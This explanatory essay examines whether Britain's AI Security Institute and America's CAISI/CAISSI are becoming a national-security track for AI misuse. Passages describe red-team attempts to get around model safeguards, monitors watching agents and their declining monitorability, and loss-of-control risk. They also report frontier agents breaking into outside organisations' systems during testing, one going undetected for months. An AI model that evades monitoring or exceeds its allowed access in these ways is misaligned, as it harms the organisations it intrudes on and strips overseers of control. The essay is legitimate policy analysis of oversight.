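# Are government AI safety institutes becoming a national-security track for AI misuse?

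## What are these institutes, and what would make them a separate security track?

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test the most capable AI models and advise officials on the dangers. Britain and the United States each set one up in November 2023 to study the risks of advanced AI in general. Both institutes now give priority to cyberattacks, biological weapons and chemical weapons.

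That change may mean governments are building a national-security track for AI, a set of bodies with its own remit, security-cleared staff, secret information and powers. This track would deal only with catastrophic misuse, which is the deliberate use of AI to cause mass casualties or disable critical systems. More common harms, such as fraud, sexual deepfakes, privacy breaches, discrimination and unsafe chatbots, would stay with the consumer-protection, data-protection and online-safety authorities that enforce general law against companies.

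### The British and American institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), known until February 2025 as the AI Safety Institute, is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. By its own account, it receives £66 million a year, has more than 100 technical staff and tests leading models before and after release. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. But ministers gave the institute no power over companies. The department's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which set out the plan to Parliament, states that the institute "is not a regulator", that it will not declare any system safe, and that it will "not hold responsibility for any release decisions".

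The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Since 2026, the NIST page that lists its tasks has used a longer name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. CAISI writes guidelines, helps industry draft voluntary standards and signs voluntary agreements with developers. It leads "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may endanger national security, and its named priorities are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also examines rival countries' AI systems for backdoors and represents the United States abroad in opposing regulation that the US government considers burdensome. CDO Magazine (2026) reported new agreements with Google DeepMind,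 Microsoft and xAI, which cover testing before release, assessments afterwards and joint research. The original design did not include enforcement here either. According to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*, the first mandate was to develop benchmarks for assessing risk and to promote best practice.

### What a test looks for

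Suppose a company has finished a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. A few weeks before release, it lets an institute run a pre-deployment test to find out whether a person of middling skill could use the model to break into a hospital's computers. The testers build a mock hospital network and recruit 40 volunteers. Twenty get the model, and the other twenty get a search engine and the usual hacking tools. If eight people in the first group break in and three in the second, the model has helped five more people in twenty to succeed. That difference is the model's uplift, or how much more a person can do with it than with whatever else is available.

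The testers then use prompts to try to get around the safeguards, the trained refusals and filters that should stop the model from helping with such a request. A model with large uplift may be fit for release if its safeguards are strong, but probably not if they are weak.

All of this assumes a closed model, which the company keeps on its own servers. Some developers instead publish the model's trained parameters, or weights, so anyone can run it privately or alter it. Users can train away the refusals in these open-weight models, and nobody can recall the copies. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. At the newer pace, a skill that first appears in a closed model in January would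 be available to anyone between May and August. Testing the closed model is therefore useful partly as a warning that gives hospitals and software makers a few months to prepare.

### Catastrophic misuse and everyday harm

The two kinds of harm differ most obviously in severity. A successful biological attack could kill thousands, whereas a phone scam using a cloned voice empties one bank account. But fraud happens every day, while mass-casualty attacks with unconventional weapons almost never happen. Peter Bergen (2026), in *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, an article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, points out that terrorists after 9/11 only experimented with crude weapons of low lethality, despite the Bush administration's fears.

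Bergen nonetheless expects AI and synthetic biology to enable well-educated terrorists to make pathogens. He takes this warning more seriously than earlier ones because it comes from leaders of the AI industry rather than politicians. This is a weak reason because those leaders, though they know their models well, also profit when people think the models are powerful. Measured uplift would be better evidence, and the institutes exist to produce it.

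Whether a harm can be undone separates the two less clearly. A bank can refund a fraud victim and a court can order a company to delete data, but nobody can recall a virus once it has begun to spread. Some everyday harms are also permanent. A sexual deepfake may keep circulating long after police catch the person who made it.

For the design of institutions, the most important difference between harms is whether society can learn from repeated cases. With everyday harms, a regulator can collect complaints, see a pattern, penalise a company and watch whether the complaints fall. The British founders had this difference in mind when they sorted the institute's early work. For privacy harms, biased outputs and psychological effects, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology planned to do part of the evaluation after release, using usage data and incident reports. For help with weapons,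 it planned to test the model's abilities directly, with experts from inside and outside government. That estimate has to come first because waiting for an incident could mean waiting until someone releases a pathogen.

Ransomware fits neither category. In September 2025 American and British investigators secured the arrest of a key member of the criminal group Scattered Spider. In its 2027 budget request, the FBI (2026) links the group to 120 network intrusions and more than $115 million in ransom payments. Ransomware resembles ordinary crime in that the motive is money and attacks are frequent enough for investigators to learn from each case. But the same kind of intrusion that locks a retailer's tills could also disable a critical system, such as a hospital or a water company. The FBI splits its cyber work between the two categories, charging part to its budget for counterterrorism and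 counterintelligence and part to its budget for criminal enterprises and federal crimes.

The difficulty is greater in model testing. An investigator at least knows who the victim was, whereas a test of how well a model breaks into networks measures its usefulness to both extortionists and saboteurs.

### The precedent of mass-casualty weapons

Security agencies were dividing threats this way long before AI. In 2005 FBI director Robert Mueller asked the bureau's new National Security Branch to design a unit for weapons of mass destruction, and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Directorate was in place by July 2006. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Bureau of Investigation* describes a structure in which the directorate coordinated work against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, alongside a Counterterrorism Division that investigated terrorist plots. Other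 parts of the bureau handled ordinary federal crime.

One of the directorate's main jobs, unlike a detective squad's, was to imagine worst cases and devise ways to prevent them, according to ScienceBlog's *Identifying the Vulnerabilities* (2016). The FBI's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* describes special agents in all 56 field offices who acted as coordinators. They met regularly with companies, universities, public health officials and local police, so that people who noticed something odd would know what it might mean and whom to call. The FBI called this "setting tripwires".

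The case for such a split rests on three features of the threat. When attacks are rare, an ordinary police squad would always have more urgent work, and it would lose its expertise between scares. Some of the necessary knowledge is secret, because a good account of how an attack might work could also help someone carry it out. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology made this argument for a state-run AI institute in 2023, saying that only governments could run national-security evaluations because these need "access to very sensitive knowledge". Finally, convicting some burglars can deter others, but a conviction after a mass poisoning comes too late to undo much of the harm.

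One argument against the split is that the same people and tools turn up on both sides of it. *Failure to Protect* (2026), a report by the Democratic staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, describes a hacker from Kosovo who broke into an American company's servers and passed the personal details of US military and government staff to the Islamic State. His 2016 conviction was the first in the United States to combine terrorism and cybercrime charges. Until he handed over the data, he would have looked like any other data thief. The FBI's forensic laboratory also serves both sides, with counterterrorism making up 21 percent of its workload. The law doesn't clearly separate the gravest weapons from others either, since the federal definition of a weapon of mass destruction that the FBI quotes includes a hand grenade.

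This precedent has recently weakened. The FBI's 2027 budget request no longer mentions a directorate. The bureau instead describes a Weapons of Mass Destruction Program inside the Counterterrorism Division, with the same leading role in preventing attacks. The Department of Homeland Security's Office of Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction has closed altogether. A December 2018 law had given it the functions, staff and budget of an older nuclear-detection office. A former head of the office had warned in The Hill that closing it would be "a grave mistake". *DHS CWMD Office to Close* (Coyle, 2026) traces the closure to the department's 2026 spending bill, which moved the office's people and money to other agencies and replaced its assistant secretary with a coordinator. Coyle thought some of the moves sensible, such as giving radiation detectors to the border agency, but expected the work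 to lose influence. The section of law that describes the office has yet to be rewritten.

The Senate Democrats, who oppose the administration, conclude that the federal government now has no office devoted to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats at home. The FBI's programme shows that the work continues. But work done inside a larger division has to compete with that division's other business, which is the problem the separate unit was meant to solve.

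### Six tests of a separate track

The precedent helps to say what an AI security track would have to look like. Six tests follow from it.

1. *A remit limited to grave threats.* A body that spends part of its time on everyday harms, or on how AI affects society at large, passes only in part. UK AISI's research areas, for instance, include cyber misuse but also the influence of AI on people's opinions and the resilience of society.

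2. *Cleared staff and secret information.* Hiring a few people from the intelligence world is not enough. Secret knowledge of real threats has to shape the tests, and the staff must be able to see it.

3. *Privileged access to models.* The body should see what outsiders cannot, above all models that are not yet public. Access that the law guarantees counts for more than access that a company grants and may withdraw.

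4. *Authority to act on findings.* Somebody in the track must be able to delay a release, require a repair or restrict who may use a model. Sending the developer a worrying report does not amount to authority.

5. *Permanence in law and budget.* The fate of the Homeland Security office is the reason for asking about both. Its statute outlived its funding, and the statute alone did not keep it open.

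6. *Separation from everyday-harm regulators.* The track should have its own staff, its own chain of command and its own channels of information. A high score here is no compliment, since a threat like ransomware can slip between two sets of officials who seldom talk.

Authority is the most important test. A body could easily pass the first three and still be only a specialised laboratory with good security. Authority would make it a separate security track, but the founding documents of both institutes offer little evidence that either has it.

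### The rival reading

Those documents fit another explanation equally well. A security track for AI may exist in which the institutes only supply measurements. Intelligence agencies would hold the threat information and judge which models are dangerous, and ministers and their departments would decide how to respond.

The American arrangement lends this some support. NIST limits CAISI to leading unclassified evaluations, so someone else presumably leads any classified ones. NIST also lists the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy, the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies among the bodies with which CAISI must coordinate. The British evidence is more ambiguous. An interim director from GCHQ could mean that the security services have moved into the institute, or that the institute has become a convenient supplier to them. According to its statement of purpose,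 the AI Security Institute exists "to inform governments so they can keep the public safe", which fits the second reading better.

The response to an alarming test result would show which of the two readings is right. If the institutes are the security track, they can act on the finding themselves or require someone else to. If the rival reading is right, they can only advise, and an agency or a minister decides what to do, perhaps based on intelligence that the testers never see.

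## How did Britain's institute come to focus on security?

Britain's institute began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce, a small team that Rishi Sunak's government set up under the technology investor Ian Hogarth. That November, when Sunak hosted an AI summit at Bletchley Park, the government turned the team into the AI Safety Institute and kept Hogarth as chair. IAPP's *Global AI Governance Law and Policy*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, gives the institute's mission as minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. This was a very wide brief, since a surprise could include a new weapon, a model that its own makers cannot control, or a change in how employers choose staff.

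The institute recruited quickly. In May 2024 the Commons science committee praised its "impressive and growing" team, according to Research Professional News, though the MPs worried that it could not access companies' unreleased models.

### What the new name covered

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the name change at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later he explained it in a statement to Parliament and in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the science committee.

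Kyle (2025) wrote in the statement *AI Security Institute* that the institute would work on "serious AI risks with security implications". His examples were the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would study these crimes with the Home Office.

Kyle removed freedom of speech and deciding what counts as bias and discrimination from the institute's remit. He said his department was handling these elsewhere, through its work on AI assurance (checking that systems are safe and responsible to adopt) and through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports new ways of reducing discrimination by AI. Neither is a regulator, so work on bias moved from a research body to other research and support programmes that could not penalise companies. In September 2026 the Joint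 Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) described the law on such harms as "patchy and confused", with many regulators and no single body to coordinate them.

From its first month, the AI Security Institute had a remit wider than catastrophic misuse. It still included fraud and child sexual abuse, which is odd for a body that is supposed to specialise in catastrophe, since police and regulators deal with these harms all the time. Kyle also ended both documents with a risk that involves no criminal or terrorist. Citing the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, he warned that danger might come "from the models themselves".

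### Had the focus always been security?

Kyle told Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". Hogarth, too, said security had been the focus from the start.

Kyle's other statements that month fit less well with the idea that nothing was changing. In his letter to Onwurah, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute "will not focus" on bias or freedom of speech, and that the change brought it into line with what the public expected of such a body. He also said he had told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether open or closed. *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025), a page from ADS, the trade body for defence and aerospace companies, carries the Munich announcement, which described the institute as "revitalised" and said that protecting the country and its citizens from crime "will become founding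 principles" of British AI policy.

Some outsiders saw a retreat from safety. One complaint, summed up in the headline of eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*, was that Keir Starmer's government wanted to please technology companies and keep in step with Washington. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, had a different worry. In its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, it argued that the partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's research arm, showed the government turning towards using frontier AI in defence, where the models' own security flaws could become a threat.

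The institute's work supports Kyle on the main point. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, drew on two years of tests in fields that included cyber, chemistry and biology, according to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*. The testers were therefore measuring dangerous skills by around the end of 2023, more than a year before the institute changed its name.

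But the founding plan also covered biased outputs, which Kyle's version excludes. His "always" accurately describes where much of the technical effort went, but not the institute's written remit. The renaming cut some of the institute's peripheral work and left its core work unchanged.

AI Now's objection goes further than the evidence. In his letter, Kyle describes Dstl's role as helping to assess the "dual-use scientific capabilities" of advanced AI, meaning knowledge that serves both medicine and weapons. This work tests models and does not put them into military service. Kyle also wrote about the collaboration in the present tense, as already under way. Still, AI Now was right that a safety institute that works closely with a defence laboratory will learn to see some risks better than others.

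### A new home at the centre of government

A bigger structural change came in July 2026, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but it got much less attention than the name change. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that serves the prime minister and the cabinet. Online safety and policy on misinformation and disinformation went to an enlarged Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS). The institute's website still places it in the old department.

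Until then, one secretary of state was responsible for both the institute and online safety. Now the people who test models for weapons risks and the people who write policy on harmful content work for different ministers. On paper, this separates the two kinds of harm more than the renaming did.

The Cabinet Office, however, explained the move as part of a drive to adopt AI across the civil service, and AI strategy and public-sector adoption moved along with the institute. A new AI Taskforce, also at the centre of government, is meant to unlock growth and prosperity. In the same reshuffle, the Investment Security Unit, which screens business deals for national-security risks, moved from the Cabinet Office to the business department. The institute's move therefore doesn't look like an attempt to build a security headquarters, since a prime minister gathering security functions around him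 would probably have kept that unit.

The institute's leadership has also changed. Jade Leung gave up her full-time posts as its chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser at the end of September 2026, for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) lists her new roles as vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the AI Taskforce. By late November, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell were signing letters as the institute's directors. Adam Beaumont, the interim director from GCHQ, did not sign them, so his background is now weaker evidence that the security services had gained influence there.

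### Money, staff and partners

The opinion article *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with bringing top technical people into government on salaries below those of private companies. The institute's yearly funding of £66 million may grow. The autumn Budget set aside another £500 million, on top of £200 million from the last spending review, but *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) divides the £500 million among frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. It is unclear how much of it will reach the institute.

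Kyle's two documents are the best guide to the institute's partners. Dstl helps judge scientific capabilities that could serve a weapons programme. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, provides expertise on cyberattack and defence. The Home Office works with the criminal misuse team. Kyle also named the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), a government-backed research partnership. He called these arrangements partnerships and collaborations. He gave the institute no authority over its partners and gave them no formal authority over it.

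The institute also has contacts outside security. In committee evidence published by the UK Parliament, a minister said it often speaks to Ofcom, the online-safety regulator, so that Ofcom can use its powers earlier in a product's life. This is some evidence against a clean split, though regular conversation is a weaker link than a joint team.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to go further in this direction by supporting Britain's private AI-assurance industry. It would develop its free testing software, Inspect, into a common standard and help set the requirements for firms that check AI in critical infrastructure. They concede that this would take it beyond its "current remit as a security research body" and would need a deliberate political decision. They propose it partly because early access to American models has become unreliable, which leaves an institute that does little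 except test them vulnerable. Their plan would make the institute less specialised and less like a security track.

### Research that has nothing to do with misuse

The AI Security Institute also studies what happens when a model itself misbehaves, whoever is using it.

Its work on monitoring is a good example. Companies increasingly use AI models as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Developers can't yet guarantee that an agent will do only what they intended, so a common precaution is to have a second model watch it. The second model reads the agent's actions and its written reasoning about its plans, and is supposed to stop the agent before it does damage. Researchers call the chance of catching an agent this way its monitorability.

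The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026, calls this a priority area and concludes from pre-deployment testing that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. It lists an incident during the institute's own testing among recent cases of AI systems not behaving as intended. An earlier paper, from May 2026, covered how AI systems may become harder to audit and investigate. The problem is the same whether or not the person who started the agent intends harm.

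Alignment, the effort to make models reliably pursue the goals their developers intend, belongs to the same area of research. The institute's interest in persuasion, or how AI shapes people's opinions, is even further from weapons. Persuasion concerns society at large, and the subject could easily have been assigned to a media regulator.

It is hard to estimate how much of the institute's effort goes into such work, because the £66 million is not broken down, but lists of topics give a rough idea. *AI Security Institute* (Lloyd, 2025), a minister's answer to a question in the House of Lords, names four groups of risk: cyber, chemical and biological, criminal misuse, and autonomous systems. Three of the four are about people misusing AI. One team may be several times the size of another, so this doesn't mean three-quarters of the money goes to misuse. It does suggest that misuse is the larger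 part of the institute's work and that loss of control, the risk of AI systems escaping human oversight, is more than a minor part.

### The package of October 2026

By autumn 2026, ministers were treating loss of control over AI as a national defence issue. On 12 October, Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, announced a set of measures at Imperial College London. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) gives the official account.

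The most concrete part was the defence of the government's own computers. Two pilots had used frontier models to help find and fix more than a thousand potential weaknesses in public systems, and Narayan extended the programme. He said a central monitoring service had already helped cut the time taken to repair known weaknesses from 50 days to eight (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). Narayan would lead the new effort jointly with the cyber minister at DCMS and the security minister.

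Another part concerned accidents with AI agents. During testing that autumn and earlier, frontier models had broken into the systems of several outside organisations, including governments. A manager at the security company Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that an OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal went undetected and undisclosed for months. Narayan asked DCMS, the NCSC and the AI Security Institute to work out how to contain such incidents, which could spread faster than the emergencies governments usually plan for. This gives the institute, which had tested models and reported on them, the new job of helping to plan the response to a live emergency.

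Ministers promised less on the law, saying they would "explore" strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to better protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services against AI, including AI that evades human control. The Bill was already going through Parliament. Ministers would also look at how organisations could report serious incidents and near misses. They left the details for later discussion with parliamentarians, experts and the operators who would have to carry out the measures.

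The most important news for the institute's daily work was that it was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, after the White House had asked companies to hold new models back from British testers. Narayan also gave the institute a leading part in shaping technical standards. He advised companies that "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system," but nothing in the package would let the institute or anyone else enforce that advice.

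### The directors' letter to the prime minister

Seven weeks later, on 29 November, the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), warned the prime minister directly about the speed of AI development in the four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. Burnham read parts of it aloud the next day to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister, and his office published it that afternoon.

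The passages he chose appear in the transcript that accompanies Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). The directors wrote that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence this speeds up development. They called it "highly uncertain" how far this would go and whether AI could one day build more capable AI with no human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. They also believed, again with high uncertainty, that on the current course AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) also reports the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on stronger systems.

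The directors told the prime minister that they could not rule out a loss of control and that the tools for preventing it were weak. They did not predict that it would happen. The monitoring results that the institute published three days later are the kind of evidence that can support such a judgement.

What Burnham read out was a diagnosis. The demands that day were his own. He called for an international agreement on four "guardrails":

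- people can control AI systems, notice when something goes wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, possibly from inside the laboratories;
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and to work with the institute on new standards, and he offered the institute's expertise to other countries. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. The institute was to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, when Burnham hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety.

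The letter most likely gave scientific backing to a change of course that had already begun. Burnham had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda, and he told the MPs that he was also drawing on talks with leading AI companies, some of which had said that intervention was needed. A more immediate reason was a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which he suspected AI tools had enabled. In November alone, the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks than in the previous six months combined.

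The episode only partly supports the rival reading, in which intelligence agencies and ministers handle the decisive part of any security track. The institute advised and the prime minister decided, much as that reading would predict. But the warning that Burnham put before Parliament came from the testers, under their own names, and he made it public within a day. The warning was also mainly about a subject that a track for catastrophic misuse would leave out.

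### A promise of legislation that has not been kept

Parliament has never passed an Act establishing the institute, though Labour ministers once planned one. While the institute was still called the AI Safety Institute, the government told the Commons science committee that it would put it on a "statutory footing", according to *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, a summary from SCL, a society for technology lawyers. The government also promised to consult shortly on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. eWeek reported that the planned bill would have made the institute an arm's-length body, with some distance from ministers.

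Even the original plan would have left the institute an adviser. A statutory footing would have made it harder to close, but would not have given it the power to issue orders. The footing's stated purpose was to strengthen the institute's voluntary work with developers.

Ministers then became vaguer. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems at the point of use. That answer addresses everyday AI products but does little to settle who should oversee a frontier model before its release. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records a member of the Lords asking in June 2026 for a power to delay dangerous launches. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that by September the government was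 refusing to back a private member's bill to ban superintelligent AI but leaving room for narrower measures on national-security risks. That same month Narayan (2026) wrote to the Commons business committee that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", without committing to any of them.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, found that Britain has no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI. It identified ten gaps, including no legal power to obtain models and no power to restrict or halt their use. The MPs praised the institute's work but pointed out that it depends on voluntary cooperation.

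Burnham's announcements twelve days later still included no legal status for the institute and no duty on developers to submit their models to it. The one bill he promised to pass, on cyber security and resilience, mainly applies to organisations that attackers might target. It tightens the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extends them to data centres and managed IT providers, and requires organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

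The institute therefore still has no permanent basis in law, even as its budget and its standing with the prime minister improve. Burnham could move it to the Cabinet Office simply by deciding to, and a later prime minister who disliked its letters could close it without an Act of Parliament.

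## How did the US centre come to focus on national security?

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute and gave it a mandate that put national security ahead of AI safety in general. The centre changed its name again in autumn 2026 because President Trump had ordered officials to stop writing "artificial intelligence", but it kept the mandate.

### The safety institute, 2023 to 2025

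The Biden administration set up the institute in November 2023 inside NIST, which develops voluntary standards and guidelines for industry. NIST is strong in measurement science and has long worked with companies, but it can't fine them or take their products off the market.

The institute started small, with an initial budget of $10 million, and a consortium of more than 280 organisations supported it. Both figures come from EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, a largely machine-written wiki entry and so a weak source. The institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, then tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet jointly with its British counterpart. It also co-hosted the first meeting of an international network of safety institutes with the State Department in San Francisco.

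By January 2025 the institute had issued two drafts of guidance on how developers should manage the risk of people misusing their models. It was therefore working on misuse before Trump returned to office, as the British institute had been before it was renamed.

### The mandate of June 2025

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the change on 3 June 2025. According to NIST (2025), he was acting under Trump's direction, and the centre would stay inside NIST. Lutnick complained that for far too long people had used national security as a guise for censorship and regulation (CDO Magazine, *AI Safety Institute Renamed as Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2025). The remark was odd given the centre's national-security remit, but he was probably objecting to security as a reason for restricting American companies, not to testing their products.

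Some supporters of the old institute were relieved. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie described the change as a continuation of the "core mission under a new name" and credited support from both parties. That description is fair for the testing, since the centre kept evaluating models for dangerous capabilities.

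The list of purposes did change. In addition to its original work on benchmarks and best practice, the centre would now evaluate capabilities "that may pose risks to national security". Its new name omits "safety", and none of the new tasks concerns harm to individuals. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* mentions risks to American consumers and the labour market just before it describes the mandate, which mentions neither.

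NIST tells the centre to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It doesn't define "demonstrable", but it most likely means risks that tests can already show. That would include a model finding a flaw in a hospital's server and writing code to exploit it, but not the possibility that a model built five years from now will escape its makers' control. The three areas are only examples, so the centre could also work on threats that aren't listed, such as nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy, which looks after the American nuclear stockpile, is one of its partners.

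Since then the centre has taken up loss of control as well. In October 2026 it published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. Its partners were the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and has its own AI security centre. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) covers cases in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take, a definition that excludes misuse. By the time the guidance appeared, models had broken into outside organisations' computers during tests, so officials could no longer dismiss such incidents as speculation, as they could have in 2025.

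### A new name in October 2026

The change from CAISI to CAISSI began with Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which Trump signed on 29 September 2026. The order required departments to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. By 2 October, NIST had posted a statement that it was working to update its communications, according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). NIST had adopted the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence by 16 October, when the incident guidance came out under it.

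The centre's new name doesn't show which systems it studies, because Trump's order gave "Super Intelligence" the existing legal definition of AI. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, including spam filters. In AI research, superintelligence usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. Wiley points out that the order did not change statutes, regulations or existing contracts.

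The mandate hardly changed either. Under the version that SSTI, an organisation that follows American science policy, reproduced in 2025, the centre was to work with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory on voluntary standards. Today's version refers only to "NIST staff". Otherwise officials have mostly replaced one abbreviation with another. Direct substitution would have made the centre's name "Center for SI Standards and Innovation", but officials chose a longer name, perhaps because it keeps most of the old acronym.

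Congress could still give the name change practical effect. Trump's order gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a legal definition of super intelligence, and Wiley expects the proposals to affect the laws that authorise NIST's work on AI standards. A definition limited to the most capable systems could narrow what the centre does. But Congress does not have to adopt the proposals. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, who guaranteed that from next year Congress would reserve the term "super intelligence" for models at or near that level. Federal agencies still mix "AI" and "super intelligence". For instance, NIST's page for the renamed centre features a research post about cheating on "AI agent evaluations".

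### Standards, rivals and foreign rules

NIST gives the centre six tasks, and only one mentions biological or chemical weapons. The other five make the centre less specialised than one would expect from its three named threats.

The centre's work on standards is closest to NIST's traditional business. NIST lists publications on the statistics of model testing and the difficulty of monitoring AI after release, and an agreement to help the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, evaluate AI before federal offices buy it. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a recruitment notice from December 2025, also describes field tests of which systems users prefer and experiments on how much AI raises people's productivity. It calls the productivity experiments "uplift studies", a term testers also use for studies of how much AI helps people with weapons. The methods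 are much the same, but the productivity results have no bearing on catastrophic misuse.

Two of the six tasks concern America's rivals. The centre compares American and foreign models, tracks who is adopting the foreign ones and reports on the state of international competition. It also looks for backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in rivals' systems. It has published assessments of several models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai. Some of this work bears on misuse, since criminals can download open-weight Chinese models as easily as anyone else. But according to NIST, the centre also measures foreign political bias in models. Washington may see a chatbot that repeats Beijing's position on Taiwan as a national-security concern, but that bias doesn't help anyone misuse the model for something like culturing a pathogen.

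"National security" is a wider category than catastrophic misuse, which matters for the question of a separate track. A body could work only on national security and spend just part of its time on weapons. Britain's institute goes beyond misuse by studying persuasion and alignment, while the American centre does so mainly by studying economic and strategic competition.

The centre is also "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. government" for testing and joint research on commercial AI. This is convenient for companies because a developer with a new model might otherwise have to deal separately with several departments and intelligence agencies, each with its own questions and security rules.

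The remaining task, opposing foreign regulation that Washington considers burdensome, looks least like safety testing. The centre must also work with NIST's staff to try to secure American "dominance" of international standards. Suppose Parliament gave Britain's institute a legal right to obtain unreleased models, filling one of the gaps that the Commons business committee found in November 2026. American companies would have to comply, and if Washington considered the law burdensome, the centre would have to argue against it, even though it and the British institute test models together.

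An office that promotes an industry has some reason to keep quiet about findings that embarrass that industry. But the centre can't compel companies to hand over their models, so it gets access only by being useful to them. A more adversarial office with no more power would probably learn less. Evidence of how the centre behaves when a test goes badly for an American company would settle the matter, but it is scarce because the centre's detailed public assessments are mostly of Chinese models.

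### What the companies agreed to

The August 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were the first of their kind. They remained in place after the change of administration, but MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that the centre had renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 the centre added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

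According to NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the companies open their models to tests before and after release and "frequently" supply versions with the safeguards weakened or removed.

Testers want versions without safeguards because a refusal can hide an ability. If an ordinary model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, the tester learns something about its safeguards but not whether it could have given a correct method. If a version without safeguards then gives a correct and detailed answer, only the safeguards keep a determined user from getting dangerous help, whereas weak safeguards matter much less if the answer is wrong. Few people outside a company get to run such a version, which makes it one of the most valuable things the centre receives.

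Staff from other agencies may join the tests, and they give feedback through TRAINS, a taskforce of government experts that the centre convenes. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

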